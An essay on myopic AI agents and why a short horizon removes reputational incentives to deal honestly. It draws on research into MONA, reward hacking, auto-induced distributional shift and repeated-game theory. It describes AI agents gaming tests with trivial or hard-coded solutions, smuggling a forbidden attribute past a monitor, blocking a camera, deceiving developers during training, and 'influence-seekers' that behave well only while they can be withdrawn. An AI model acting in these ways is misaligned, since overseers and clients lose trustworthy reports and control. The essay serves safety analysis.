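# Myopic AI agents and the loss of reputational incentives

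## What a myopic agent is and what a reputation asks of it

A myopic AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own and whose objective gives little or no weight to anything that happens after its current step or task. AI safety researchers have proposed myopia as a safety property, because an agent that doesn't value later gains has no reason to deceive anyone now to get them. But myopia also removes or weakens the incentive to maintain a good reputation, which strangers rely on heavily when they trade, because a reputation is worth protecting only to someone who values the future business it will bring.

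Suppose an agent regularly pays a client's bills and earns a fee of 50 each time. On any one job, it could instead keep the 400 it was given to pay them. The client would notice and drop it, other clients would hear of it, and the agent would get no more work. An agent that values its later fees has to weigh 400 now against a long run of 50s, and may well find that honesty pays better. An agent that gives no weight to anything after the current job compares only 400 with 50 and ignores the loss of future work.

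Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model nearly the same choice. Their agent earns a fee on each unit of money clients entrust to it. It can take some fraction of that money at any point, but doing so ruins its reputation and makes it start again from a worse position. (In the example, the agent's fee rate is one eighth if it can take everything it holds.) They have real systems in mind. The x402 protocol, launched in May 2025, lets software pay for data and computing over the web. ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, sets up public registers of agents' identities and of the feedback clients give them. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, covers cases where a client pays in advance and an evaluator decides whether the agent gets the money.

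The agents in their model look ahead, however. Before accounting for future payoffs, Gatta and colleagues compute what they call the myopic incentive, which is the payoff from cheating today minus the payoff from honest work today. In the example this *one-shot gain* is 350, ignoring any costs. A myopic agent profits from cheating whenever the one-shot gain is positive. For a far-sighted agent with a valuable reputation, a positive gain is necessary for cheating to be profitable but usually not enough.

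### Episodes, horizons and the discount factor

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things out and receives a numerical reward for the results. An *episode* is one self-contained run of a task, over which the training process adds up the agent's reward. In the running example, one job is one episode, but an episode could be defined differently. If ten jobs made up an episode, an agent that looked no further than the end of its episode would still count the fees from the remaining jobs, and would have something to lose until the tenth. An agent is therefore always myopic relative to some unit of time, and calling it myopic without naming that unit is incomplete.

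An agent's *horizon* is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its actions. A horizon can be a sharp cut-off, such as the end of an episode, or it can fade out gradually. Gradual fading is usually described with a *discount factor*, written δ, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the weight of a payoff one period later. A payoff two periods later gets the weight δ², and so on. With δ = 0.9, the next fee of 50 counts as 45 and the one after it as 40.5. With δ = 0.5, they count as 25 and 12.5. With δ = 0, every later fee counts as nothing, and the agent is fully myopic. An agent with δ = 0.05 values the next fee at 2.5, so it is not strictly myopic, but for a client with 400 at risk the difference is slight.

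*Open Problems with Myopia*, an often-cited LessWrong post by Xu and Hubinger, defines "time-limited myopic" agents as those with "a time discount rate of zero". Xu and Hubinger mean a discount *factor* of zero, where the factor δ is the number that multiplies a payoff for each year of delay. Writers on reinforcement learning often call this multiplier the "discount rate", but to an economist a discount rate of zero means the opposite, that the agent values future payoffs as much as present ones. *Discounting 101* (Prest, 2020), an explainer on climate policy, gives the economist's formula: the present value of a sum FV due in t years is FV/(1+r)^t, where r is the discount rate. At a rate of 3%, a fee of 50 due in a year is worth about 48.5 today. At a rate of zero it is worth the full 50, even if it is due in two hundred years. Since δ = 1/(1+r), full myopia corresponds to a rate that grows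 without limit.

Xu and Hubinger also distinguish two things that the word "myopia" often conflates. *Myopic training* rewards only near-term results, while in *myopic cognition* the agent itself reasons only about near-term results. Myopic training may produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, and they admit that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely. A client with money at stake has to deal with the agent's actual objective, whatever the training was meant to instil, so "myopic agent" here always means an agent whose objective is myopic.

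Xu and Hubinger's main illustration is a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. A myopic reward-maximiser should press it. Xu and Hubinger want agents that press reliably, because an agent that holds back is giving up reward now for more reward later, and an AI system that deceived its developers during training would be doing much the same. If the reward of 1 is replaced by the client's 400 and the −10 by the lost fees, the agent that presses reliably takes the money. The same trait reassures the developer and alarms the client, and both reactions are reasonable.

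A commenter on the post objected that the example makes little sense because an action in one episode should not change the reward in another. Someone explained in reply that the example breaks the independence of episodes on purpose, to reveal any hidden concern for the future. In markets, episodes are routinely dependent. Clients remember what the agent did on one job, which affects whether it gets another and what that job pays. Reputation therefore links episodes that the myopic agent's objective treats as separate.

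The running example assumes that the agent wants money. Myopia determines how far ahead an agent looks, not what it wants. Xu and Hubinger's standard case of a myopic agent is an imitator, which tries at each step to do what a human would do and never imitates badly now to make imitation easier later. An imitator of an honest bookkeeper would leave the 400 alone, however short its horizon. They also point out that an agent could myopically pursue the goal of *not* pressing the button. So a myopic agent need not be dishonest, but if its goal within the job does not already rule out taking the money, concern for its later prospects will not stop it.

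### What a reputation needs in order to work

A reputation is a record of past conduct on which others base their future dealings. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on how agents might hand tasks to people and to each other, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish reputation from trust. They use reputation to mean the public, verifiable history, and trust to mean a private threshold that a particular client sets for a particular task, so an agent with an excellent record may still fail to get a risky job. They expect reputation to give agents a strong incentive to behave reliably because a damaged one would limit what an agent can earn later, so the incentive depends entirely on later earnings.

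The value of an agent's record depends on both how favourable its evaluations are and how much evidence supports them. Gatta and colleagues call these level and maturity, and assume that clients bring business only where both are present. An agent with three glowing reviews attracts less business than one with three hundred. An agent's *reputational stake* is the value to it of the future business it would lose if caught cheating. Reputation deters cheating when that stake, discounted to the present, exceeds the one-shot gain.

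A better record also raises the temptation to take the money, because clients entrust larger sums to agents they think well of. If the sum in the example doubles, the fee rises to 100, the amount the agent can take rises to 800, and the one-shot gain rises from 350 to 700. A far-sighted agent also has more to lose, since its later fees would be larger too, but a myopic agent doesn't take those fees into account.

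This can produce a misleading record. Suppose that taking a client's money immediately costs the agent 175, however much it takes, perhaps because it has to pay for a new account. If the fee rate is one eighth and the agent can take the full amount, the formula of Gatta and colleagues implies that cheating pays more today than honesty only on jobs above 200. A myopic agent would then handle every smaller job honestly and collect good reviews. A client who trusted those reviews and handed over 400 would lose the money. The reviews would have been accurate, but the honesty they described would not have come from concern for the agent's reputation.

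A record can keep an agent honest only if there are future fees to earn and the agent's objective gives them weight.

The agent must also have a lasting identity, so that the record stays attached to whoever earned it. A long-lived name on a register is not enough. Gatta and colleagues distinguish *protocol identity*, a persistent identifier within a system, from *economic identity*, which leads to a person or firm that others can hold to account. ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity, so an observer can see everything done under an identifier and still not know who controls it or how many other identifiers the same party controls.

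Finally, someone must notice and report misconduct, and others must read the report and change how they deal with the offender. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, show how this works among players who are randomly paired each round. Each player can cooperate or cheat, and everyone can see the full history of play. Suppose all players follow one rule: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who kept the rule last round, and cheat anyone who broke it. If players cannot change their names, and no more than half of them leave after each round, nobody gains by breaking the rule. The victim need never meet the cheater again, because the cheater's next partner carries out the punishment.

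Real observers are less diligent. Friedman and Resnick mention that the founder of eBay had to urge users to leave negative feedback when it was warranted, because users apparently feared getting the same in return. Agents can also influence what observers see. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

### Three agents with little to lose

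A client who finds that an agent has taken the 400 may be dealing with any of three different kinds of agent that are easy to confuse.

A myopic agent does not care about the future. It has more work ahead, and clients would recognise it and act on what they know. It will lose 50 repeatedly, but its objective gives those losses no weight.

**The agent that has no future.** Its owner (the person or firm that deploys it and can be held to account for it) is about to retire it, perhaps because a newer system is ready. This agent may have a discount factor of 1, meaning it would give full weight to later fees if there were any. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players never know in advance when they will leave. Friedman and Resnick note that players who could choose when to leave would be tempted to cheat just before doing so. They also note that the chance of staying for another round acts like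 a discount factor, although their model has no explicit discounting. In the example, an agent with δ = 1 and a one-in-ten chance of still being in service for the next job values that job's fee at 5, as does an agent with δ = 0.1 that is certain to stay.

**The agent that can discard its identity.** This agent values its future, but its misdeeds do not follow it there. Friedman and Resnick retell a 1998 report of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out and drove her away, she turned up in other groups with new stories. An agent that can do this loses only the time and money it takes to start over when it cheats. If the agent in the example gains 350 by cheating once, then spends the time of three jobs finding a client under a new name, it forgoes 150 in fees and comes out 200 ahead. Gatta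 and colleagues are mainly concerned with this kind of agent.

Players have less reason to abandon a bad reputation if starting over under a new name puts them at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick find that a good deal of cooperation survives even when players can change names freely, provided that newcomers, including honest ones, "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players for a while. They also prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better once players make occasional mistakes or a few are malicious.

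All three agents weigh an immediate gain against a loss that counts for little or nothing. The loss is small for different reasons, so different changes would enlarge it. If the owner of the retiring agent promises it another year of work, the 400 looks less attractive. If the client insists on a name that the agent cannot shed, the agent with the disposable identity has to consider its next client. The myopic agent would take the money in either case, because both measures work by making the future worth more, and it multiplies the future by zero. An agent can be in more than one of these positions at once, so an owner who has dealt with disposable identities may still have a myopic agent. The rest of the discussion concerns the myopic agent.

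There are three kinds of proposals to replace the missing stake. The first puts something of value at risk now, through either a *bond*, which the agent or its owner hands over beforehand and forfeits on proven misconduct (the forfeiture is called *slashing*), or *escrow*, in which a third party holds the payment until someone has checked the work. The second relies on outside enforcement, through contracts, mediators that act on the agents' behalf, or an owner who has to answer for what the agent does. The third trains the agent to have a *disposition* to deal honestly, meaning a tendency to do so whether or not the agent benefits in the case at hand.

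## How an agent is made myopic and which incentives that removes

Much of the conduct that AI safety researchers fear from a capable system requires it to give up something now for a later gain. A system that wants something its developers would forbid has to forgo it and behave well while they are watching. Waiting for a better moment means giving up the present one, and trying to steer later episodes uses up effort or reward in this one. An agent with nothing to gain later has no motive to make any of these sacrifices, as Xu and Hubinger argue about deception in *Open Problems with Myopia*.

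*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts readers' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Driving readers away improves only later predictions, so a recommender that counts only the present one has no incentive to do it. Krueger and colleagues point out that myopia discourages a whole class of strategies at once, so the developer need not have foreseen this one. They add that removing the incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, and the recommender may still drive readers away by accident.

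Myopia may also make a bad agent easier to detect. Redwood Research's essay *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI system control over its own training reward inside a sealed environment. An agent that wants only reward in the current episode should take the offer, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to deploy it. The test works only on an agent that does not protect its reputation with developers. An agent may not believe the offer, which Redwood Research regards as a serious practical problem.

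### The button and the client's money

In Xu and Hubinger's button test, pressing a button gives the agent a reward of 1 now and −10 in the next episode. An agent that presses every time gets 1 in the first episode and −9 in every later one, while an agent that never presses gets 0 throughout. The developer hopes to see the agent press, even though pressing repeatedly lowers its total reward. For an agent with discount factor δ, a single press is worth 1 − 10δ, so it presses only if δ is below 0.1.

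A fully myopic agent presses the button and takes the client's 400 for the same reason, so a developer can't keep the first behavior and remove the second by making the agent more myopic.

Partial myopia can be worse than either extreme. An agent with δ = 0.5 values a press at 1 − 5 = −4, so it refrains and fails the developer's test. Its later fees from the client, discounted in the same way, total at most 50 however long the business would have lasted, so it takes the one-shot gain of 350. This agent looks far enough ahead to mislead its developers over one episode, but not far enough for its clients' future business to restrain it.

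A long horizon does not by itself make an agent honest. An agent that values its reputation wants to avoid being caught, which it can do by dealing honestly or by hiding its misconduct. Myopia removes both the reputational reason not to steal and the reason to hide a theft from next month's clients.

### Training on one step at a time

A developer cannot directly set an agent's internal discount factor, but can control which rewards count towards which action during training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use this control to build a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The method is aimed at *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through conduct that its designer would not have wanted. It addresses the multi-step kind, where no single step is enough, as when an agent first disables a sensor and then does what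 the sensor would have caught.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose, at each step *i*, the action that maximises

r(i) + δ·r(i+1) + δ²·r(i+2) + … up to the end of the episode,

where r(i) is the reward at step *i*. An early action gets credit for everything it makes possible later in the episode, including later cheating. The one-step objective keeps only the first term, r(i), which is the same as setting δ to 0. Here the agent is myopic relative to the step, which is a shorter unit than the episode.

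An agent trained this way may be useless for long tasks, since nothing rewards groundwork. So Farquhar and colleagues add a second term and maximise

r(i) + A(i),

where A(i) is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The foresight now comes from the overseer. An early step that helps in a way the overseer understands earns approval, and one that helps only through a scheme the overseer can't follow earns nothing extra.

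In a made-up example, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests score 0.9, but the program passes only some of them and scores 0.6. Trivial tests score 0.8, and the program passes them all and scores 1. With δ = 1, ordinary training adds the two scores, which gives 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.8 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. One-step training favours thorough tests because it counts only the score for the tests themselves. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trivial tests as a trick, as long as they look slightly worse.

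Farquhar and colleagues also prove a small theorem about this, using diagrams of what causes what in a task. An agent has a "control incentive" over a quantity if it could do better by controlling it. An ordinary agent has such incentives over the present state and every later state and reward. A MONA agent has them only over the present state, reward and approval. A client's opinion of the agent at the next job is a later state, so the theorem also covers reputation, though Farquhar and colleagues do not discuss it. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising to a human rater.

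### What MONA prevented and what it cost

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three settings, each built so that cheating would pay.

- **Writing tests.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote test cases and then code, much as in the example above. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its measured score rose while its score on separate, high-quality tests stayed poor. Under MONA the measured score was lower and the score on the separate tests was higher. Both methods used the same rewards.
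- **Loan applications.** The same model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to smuggle nationality past a monitor through the tone of its summary. It described identical finances more doubtfully for an English teacher than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.
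- **Blocking a camera.** On a small grid, an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. If it first pushes the other box in front of the camera, it can score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The one-step agent did not.

The camera setting has the clearest figures. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from Google DeepMind's released data that a neural network under ordinary training ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and doing the intended task 7.7% of the time. Under MONA, it cheated 0.0% of the time and did the task 99.9% of the time. Heath is an independent researcher, but these figures come from the original runs and are not an independent replication.

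The comparison also assumes an overseer with perfect foresight. Heath replaced that overseer with a model trained on examples to predict good and bad conduct. In Heath's best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, so the run is poor evidence that the task can be done safely. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, which is plausible, since that run had 1,536 training steps and the original runs had about a million.

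Farquhar and colleagues say that even with good oversight, MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Their example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it beforehand, so MONA would probably not have found it. In their view, the loss was not worth accepting for the systems of 2025, and they recommended closer monitoring of those systems first.

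How far the overseer's approval may depend on results turns out to matter a great deal. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish each job and used the outcome as the approval for the first step. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality again, this time for the frozen copy's benefit. They conclude that approval should rest on whether a plan seems good to the overseer and not on what it then brings about. Client reviews are outcomes in this sense. A bill-paying agent's overseer may therefore disapprove of taking the 400 because she expects clients to leave, but under MONA's rule she should not wait to see whether they do. (The use of approval to pass an owner's reputational losses on to an agent belongs with contracts and liability, below.)

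MONA does not prevent cheating that fits into a single step. An agent in the test-writing task could write decent tests and then write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues saw this as a remaining problem, though one that is easier to detect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in September 2026, lists hard-coded solutions to automated tests among the ways current agents often cheat. Taking a client's 400 is also a single-step cheat, because it needs no groundwork and the agent gets the money at once. So MONA stops an agent from spending a month winning a client's confidence *in order to* rob it, but has no effect on the theft itself unless the overseer's approval counts against it.

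In a June 2025 podcast interview with MONA co-author David Lindner, Daniel Filan asked what stops a myopic agent from writing trivial tests if they earn the same first-step score as thorough ones. Lindner granted that in that case training would not push the agent either way, and its initial habits would determine which it wrote. He thought the language model scoring the tests had slightly favoured thorough ones, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. Filan's objection seems right as far as it goes, because myopia removes a reason to cheat without adding a reason to be honest.

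Filan also raised an argument he credited to the researcher Richard Ngo. If an overseer decides whether to approve actions by imagining their consequences, the agent learns to choose actions whose imagined consequences she likes. An AI system writing a novel might open with a paragraph that leads towards propaganda, and the overseer might approve it because she imagines the result as a book that sells. Although this training is myopic, it rewards the agent for planning towards the long-term outcomes the overseer imagines.

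### Seeking a return on one action

The approval term lets a developer reward each action separately, and Redwood Research bases a safety argument on this. *Fitness-Seekers* contrasts two kinds of agent that training might produce. One tries to maximize reward over the whole episode, so all its actions in the episode work towards the same end. The other tries to maximize the return on its current action, meaning that action's reward plus the discounted rewards that follow it, so each action in effect serves only its own return.

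Developers usually train language models with a single reward at the end of an episode. Every action's return is then that final reward, so the two agents behave alike. They behave differently when different actions are rewarded by different standards, as under MONA. Redwood Research suggests that a developer could first train with separate approvals to get the selfish agent, then set the approval term to about zero for real work. Each action's return would again equal the final reward, and the selfish agent would be as productive as the other.

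An agent whose actions each maximize only their own return might still be less dangerous than one whose actions share a goal. Seizing power would be nearly impossible in a single action, but an agent whose actions share a goal can spread the work over a long episode. If each action maximizes only its own return, early actions would have to take risks for later ones, which would have no incentive to benefit the early ones.

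Redwood Research does not rely heavily on this argument. Once the later actions controlled the reward, repaying the earlier ones would require very little sacrifice, so even slight concern for the earlier actions might be enough for collusion. The choice of horizon raises the same problem. MONA also does not guarantee selfish agents, since training may instead produce a disorganized mix of habits. The argument is conceptual, and no experiment supports it yet.

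Suppose that ten jobs make up one episode. With ordinary rewards, an agent that steals on the first job forfeits the fees from the other nine, and an agent of either kind takes that loss into account. Under MONA's one-step objective, the return on the first job is that job's reward plus the approval, so it excludes the later fees. If the developer then switches to a single reward after the tenth job, the return includes them again. An agent may therefore have a reason to protect its reputation for a whole episode or not at all, depending on how its developer assigned rewards, and a client can't tell which from outside.

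### Ways in which the future gets back in

All of this supposes that training delivers the myopia it aims at. Krueger and colleagues built a deliberately simple test of that. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent half a point more now than cooperating, whatever it did before, but cooperating adds a full point to its next reward. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with a discount factor of 0, which should make them defect because only the immediate reward counts, and treated mostly cooperative play as a failure.

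Plain learning algorithms nearly always passed the test, but agents could fail it once Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop, a second training process that compares whole learners. In the version they mainly used, several learners train in parallel, and at intervals the process replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Cooperators do better over an interval, so they get copied. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often failed the test, although each was still learning with a discount factor of 0.

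Failures also occurred without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, again with a discount factor of 0. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. If its previous move were equally likely to have been either action, it would estimate the reward at 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and would defect. But an agent mostly repeats itself, so it usually cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. This brings the two estimates closer together. Krueger and colleagues informally compare this to an agent reasoning that if it is cooperating now, it was probably cooperating before.

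Such a failure could bring back the behaviour that concern for reputation produces, though not necessarily the concern itself. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the agent's last move works like a record, because past cooperation earns it better terms today. A firm would be running an outer loop if it tried out many versions of a bill-paying agent on clients with long memories and kept whichever had earned the most after a hundred jobs. It would tend to keep agents that looked after their records, even if it had trained each of them on one job at a time. It would also keep agents that hid their thefts well, since the firm selects only on earnings. None of this requires the agent to think about the future. The basic learner in the prisoner's dilemma test, for example, is a single adjustable number that sets its chance of defecting.

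To remove this benefit, Krueger and colleagues propose "context swapping", in which learners rotate through copies of the environment so that the reward for one learner's cooperation goes to the next learner to arrive. This brought cooperation down to nearly the baseline in their simple tests, with some exceptions of up to 20%, but it did not work in their simulation of news recommendation. Moving an agent to a new client after every job, with no shared record, would remove the benefit of a good reputation in much the same way.

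### Agents that reason their way past myopia

A myopic agent might also act for the future because its choice is evidence about the past. Xu and Hubinger work this out for the button. The agent expects its earlier selves to reason much as it does. If it refrains, they probably refrained too, and it avoids the −10. If it presses, they probably pressed, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9. Refraining therefore looks better by 9, even to an agent that cares only about the present episode. Choosing as though one's choice settled what similar agents do is called *superrationality*.

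This reasoning protects the client less than one might hope. When a client hands over 400, the agent can already see that its record is good enough to get the job. It has the benefit whatever its earlier selves did, so being honest now would tell it nothing useful. The reasoning would protect the client only if the agent asked which general policy would have served it best before it knew its situation, and then stuck to that policy. Xu and Hubinger consider agents roughly like this, which might defer to the wishes of past versions of themselves because they suspect that their own existence depended on it. Such an agent might leave the money alone, but it might also play along with its developers to get deployed.

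A commenter on Xu and Hubinger's post instead expects the usual reinforcement learning methods to favour defection in such dilemmas if training includes similar situations, except when selection is among whole agents. Xu and Hubinger also suggest a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would always defect against its own copies without considering which agent it is. If such an agent were built, the client would lose whatever protection superrationality gave.

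Uncertainty about the time is a separate problem. Suppose that pressing the button reduces the reward of every agent that acts after step 1,000 by 10, and the agent does not know which step it is at. If it thinks it is past step 1,000 with probability *q*, its expected reward from pressing is 1 − 10*q*, so it refrains once *q* exceeds 10%. Xu and Hubinger give a second case, in which two myopic players face a prisoner's dilemma with a 50% chance that their actions get swapped. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each −1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1, so with the swap each expects 0.5. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

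The difficulty with reputation is that an agent usually knows whether a bad one has already hurt it. The main penalty for a bad reputation is not getting work, and an agent deciding what to do with a client's money has evidently been given work. The uncertainty could matter if the penalty were worse terms that the agent discovered only after acting, or if the agent suspected that the job was a test. If it suspected a test, it might leave the 400 alone because an examiner would punish it within the same episode, which is a present penalty rather than a reputational one. That protects real clients for as long as the agent can't tell them from examiners. Xu and Hubinger, however, worry that the same uncertainty may lead an agent to deceive in case it is still in training.

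Redwood Research describes a more worrying route that starts with the developers' own training. Developers who catch an agent grabbing reward in an honest test will probably train against that behaviour. This may leave an agent that wants to stay in use and gives up immediate reward to do so, which Redwood Research calls an "influence-seeker". It also expects that if an agent has even slight long-term goals, they will come to dominate as it reflects, because a desire for immediate reward does little to preserve itself.

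An influence-seeker cares about its reputation, at least with whoever decides whether to keep it running. It would pay the client's bills and leave the 400 alone as long as a complaint could get it withdrawn. Its record would look the same as an honest agent's, but it would have a reason to steal once the people reading that record could no longer act on it.

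## Why reputation works only on agents that value the future

A short calculation shows how patient an agent must be for reputation to keep it honest. Let f be the fee for one job, G the amount the agent could steal instead, and p the *detection probability*, the chance that someone notices a theft and punishes it. Suppose that one job arrives per period, all jobs are alike, and punishment means nobody hires the agent again.

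An honest agent earns f today and f on every later job. At discount factor δ, the later fees are worth

δf + δ²f + δ³f + … = δf/(1−δ)

to the agent now. This sum is its reputational stake. An agent that steals gets G today and keeps the later fees only if it gets away with the theft, which happens with probability 1−p. Honest dealing therefore pays when

f + δf/(1−δ) ≥ G + (1−p) × δf/(1−δ),

which simplifies to

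p × δf/(1−δ) ≥ G − f.

The left side of the inequality is the future business the agent can expect to lose by stealing, and the right side is the one-time gain. An agent might instead plan to steal on every job until someone catches it. That case leads to the same inequality, so an agent that wouldn't steal once wouldn't steal repeatedly either.

In the running example, f is 50 and G is 400, so the one-shot gain is 350, or seven fees. If clients always notice a theft, the stake must be worth at least seven fees, which requires δ to be at least 0.875. If they notice half the time, the stake must be worth at least fourteen fees, and δ must be at least 0.933. If they notice one theft in ten, δ must be at least 0.986.

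With a fee of 50, an agent's stake in its reputation is 450 at a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and 50 at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0 the stake is zero, whatever the fee. An agent that presses the button in Xu and Hubinger's test must have δ below 0.1, so its stake on a fee of 50 is below 6.

### Patience multiplied by survival

An agent's later fees are worth less to it if its owner may retire it, just as they are if the agent is impatient. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) multiplies a player's own discount factor by its chance of still being in business one period later, and calls the product the *effective discount factor*. This product replaces δ in the honesty condition.

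Suppose the agent gives the next fee a weight of 0.98 and has a 90% chance of still being in service for the next job. The product is 0.882, which is above the 0.875 threshold that applies when detection is certain, so the agent does not take the money. If the owner becomes slightly more likely to replace the agent and its chance of staying in service drops to 88%, the product falls to 0.862 and the agent takes the money, although its values have not changed.

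Even an agent that values later fees in full needs a survival chance of at least 87.5% per job to recover the 350 it forgoes by being honest. At that chance, it can expect seven more jobs, each with a fee of 50.

For an owner with ordinary commercial patience, survival matters far more than time preference. At a discount rate of 3% a year and one job a day, time preference alone gives the next fee a weight of about 0.9999, so the effective discount factor is almost exactly the chance of surviving to the next job.

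### What patience makes possible

The honesty condition is a special case of a general result about repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice again and again. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) set out the classical version of the result in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If the game goes on forever and the players discount the future little enough, every outcome that gives each player more than the worst the others could hold it to can arise in some equilibrium.

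The proof relies on a threat. Everyone plays their part until somebody deviates, and from then on the others hold the deviator to the lowest payoff they can force on it. This permanent loss outweighs any momentary gain from deviating, provided the player cares enough about future payoffs.

One weakness of this argument is that punishing someone forever may hurt the punishers, who would then prefer not to do it. Fudenberg and Maskin describe an earlier version by the economist James Friedman that avoids this problem. After a deviation, the players do what they would have done if they had met only once, and nobody gains by departing from that. Refusing to hire a thief is a punishment of this sort, because a client who expects the agent to steal again loses nothing by turning it away.

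Honesty is possible only if an agent is patient enough, but patience doesn't guarantee it, since the folk theorem also allows equilibria in which nobody ever trusts anybody. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma in which the players defect in every round of every equilibrium if δ is below one half, and permanent cooperation becomes possible at exactly one half. The honesty condition has the same kind of threshold, so in the running example, raising a fully myopic agent's δ from 0 to 0.3, or even to 0.8, would not make honesty possible.

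### A known last job

So far we have assumed that there is always another job, or at least a fair chance of one. If everybody knows which job is last, reputation can fail even for an agent with δ = 1.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) starts from this difficulty. Two players meet for N rounds. In each round, both earn 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns a > 1 and the other earns b < 0. Each player's total payoff is the sum over all rounds, without discounting.

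In the last round, the players have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. In the round before, both know they will defect in the last round whatever they do now, so again neither has a reason to hold back. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first, and game theorists call it *backward induction*. Two perfectly patient players end up with nothing when they could have had nearly N each.

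Reputation would also fail to keep a bill-paying agent honest if its owner announced that it would do ten jobs and then retire. The client with the tenth job would expect the agent to keep the money, and so wouldn't hire it. The ninth job would then be the last, and the same reasoning would rule out that job and each one before it. A fully myopic agent would keep the money even without this reasoning, because it treats every job as its last.

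Kreps and colleagues found the conclusion disturbing, because people in experiments usually cooperate for a while. To explain this, they suppose that one player thinks there is a small probability ε that the other can only play *Tit-for-Tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. An ordinary self-interested player then has a reason to imitate Tit-for-Tat. If it ever defects unprovoked, it reveals that it is not a Tit-for-Tat player. Backward induction then leads both players to defect in every remaining round, so it earns nothing more. Defecting is therefore worth at most a, while continuing the imitation is worth an amount that grows with the number of rounds left.

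Kreps and colleagues prove that the self-interested player is certain to keep imitating as long as more than

(2a − 4b + 2ε)/ε

rounds remain. If a is 1.5, b is −1 and ε is 10%, that comes to 72 rounds. In a game of a thousand rounds, the imitation lasts for at least the first 928. They point out that the bound is loose, so in practice cooperation could last much longer. What matters most is that the figure doesn't depend on N. However long the game, only a limited number of rounds near the end go wrong.

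The argument holds under a range of assumptions about what the players know. Kreps and colleagues show that it survives even if the second player knows that the first isn't a Tit-for-Tat player, as long as the first isn't sure that the second knows. The first player still imitates Tit-for-Tat, and the second acts as if it believes the imitation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* finds that even a very small departure from common knowledge of when the game ends is enough for cooperation. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory of Kreps and colleagues on people in the laboratory, and it appeared to predict play well.

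The effect depends on what the doubt is about. In the MIT lecture notes *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) describes a chain store that might fight competitors entering its markets. A small chance that the chain always fights deters competitors until near the end of the game, but a small chance that it always gives way changes nothing. Fudenberg and Maskin show that by choosing the right small doubt, a theorist can produce any outcome that the folk theorem allows.

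This argument doesn't apply to a myopic agent. Every step of the proof compares a gain now with payoffs in later rounds, which Kreps and colleagues count at full value. A self-interested player who gives later rounds no value compares only the current round's payoffs, so defecting is better whatever the other player does and whatever the size of ε.

A client can learn more from an agent's record when the agent is myopic. In the game studied by Kreps and colleagues, a self-interested player and a true Tit-for-Tat player behave identically for the first 928 rounds, so a second player who began with a 10% belief that the first was Tit-for-Tat still holds that belief afterward. Fully myopic agents can't keep up that imitation. One that had a real chance to take 400 last month and didn't is very probably honest by disposition, since an agent that cared only about the money would have taken it.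 A record can therefore help clients identify honest myopic agents, even though it gives myopic agents no reason to behave honestly. The evidence is good only for jobs about as tempting as those on the record, and someone loses 400 each time a dishonest agent is found this way.

### Which side has to be patient

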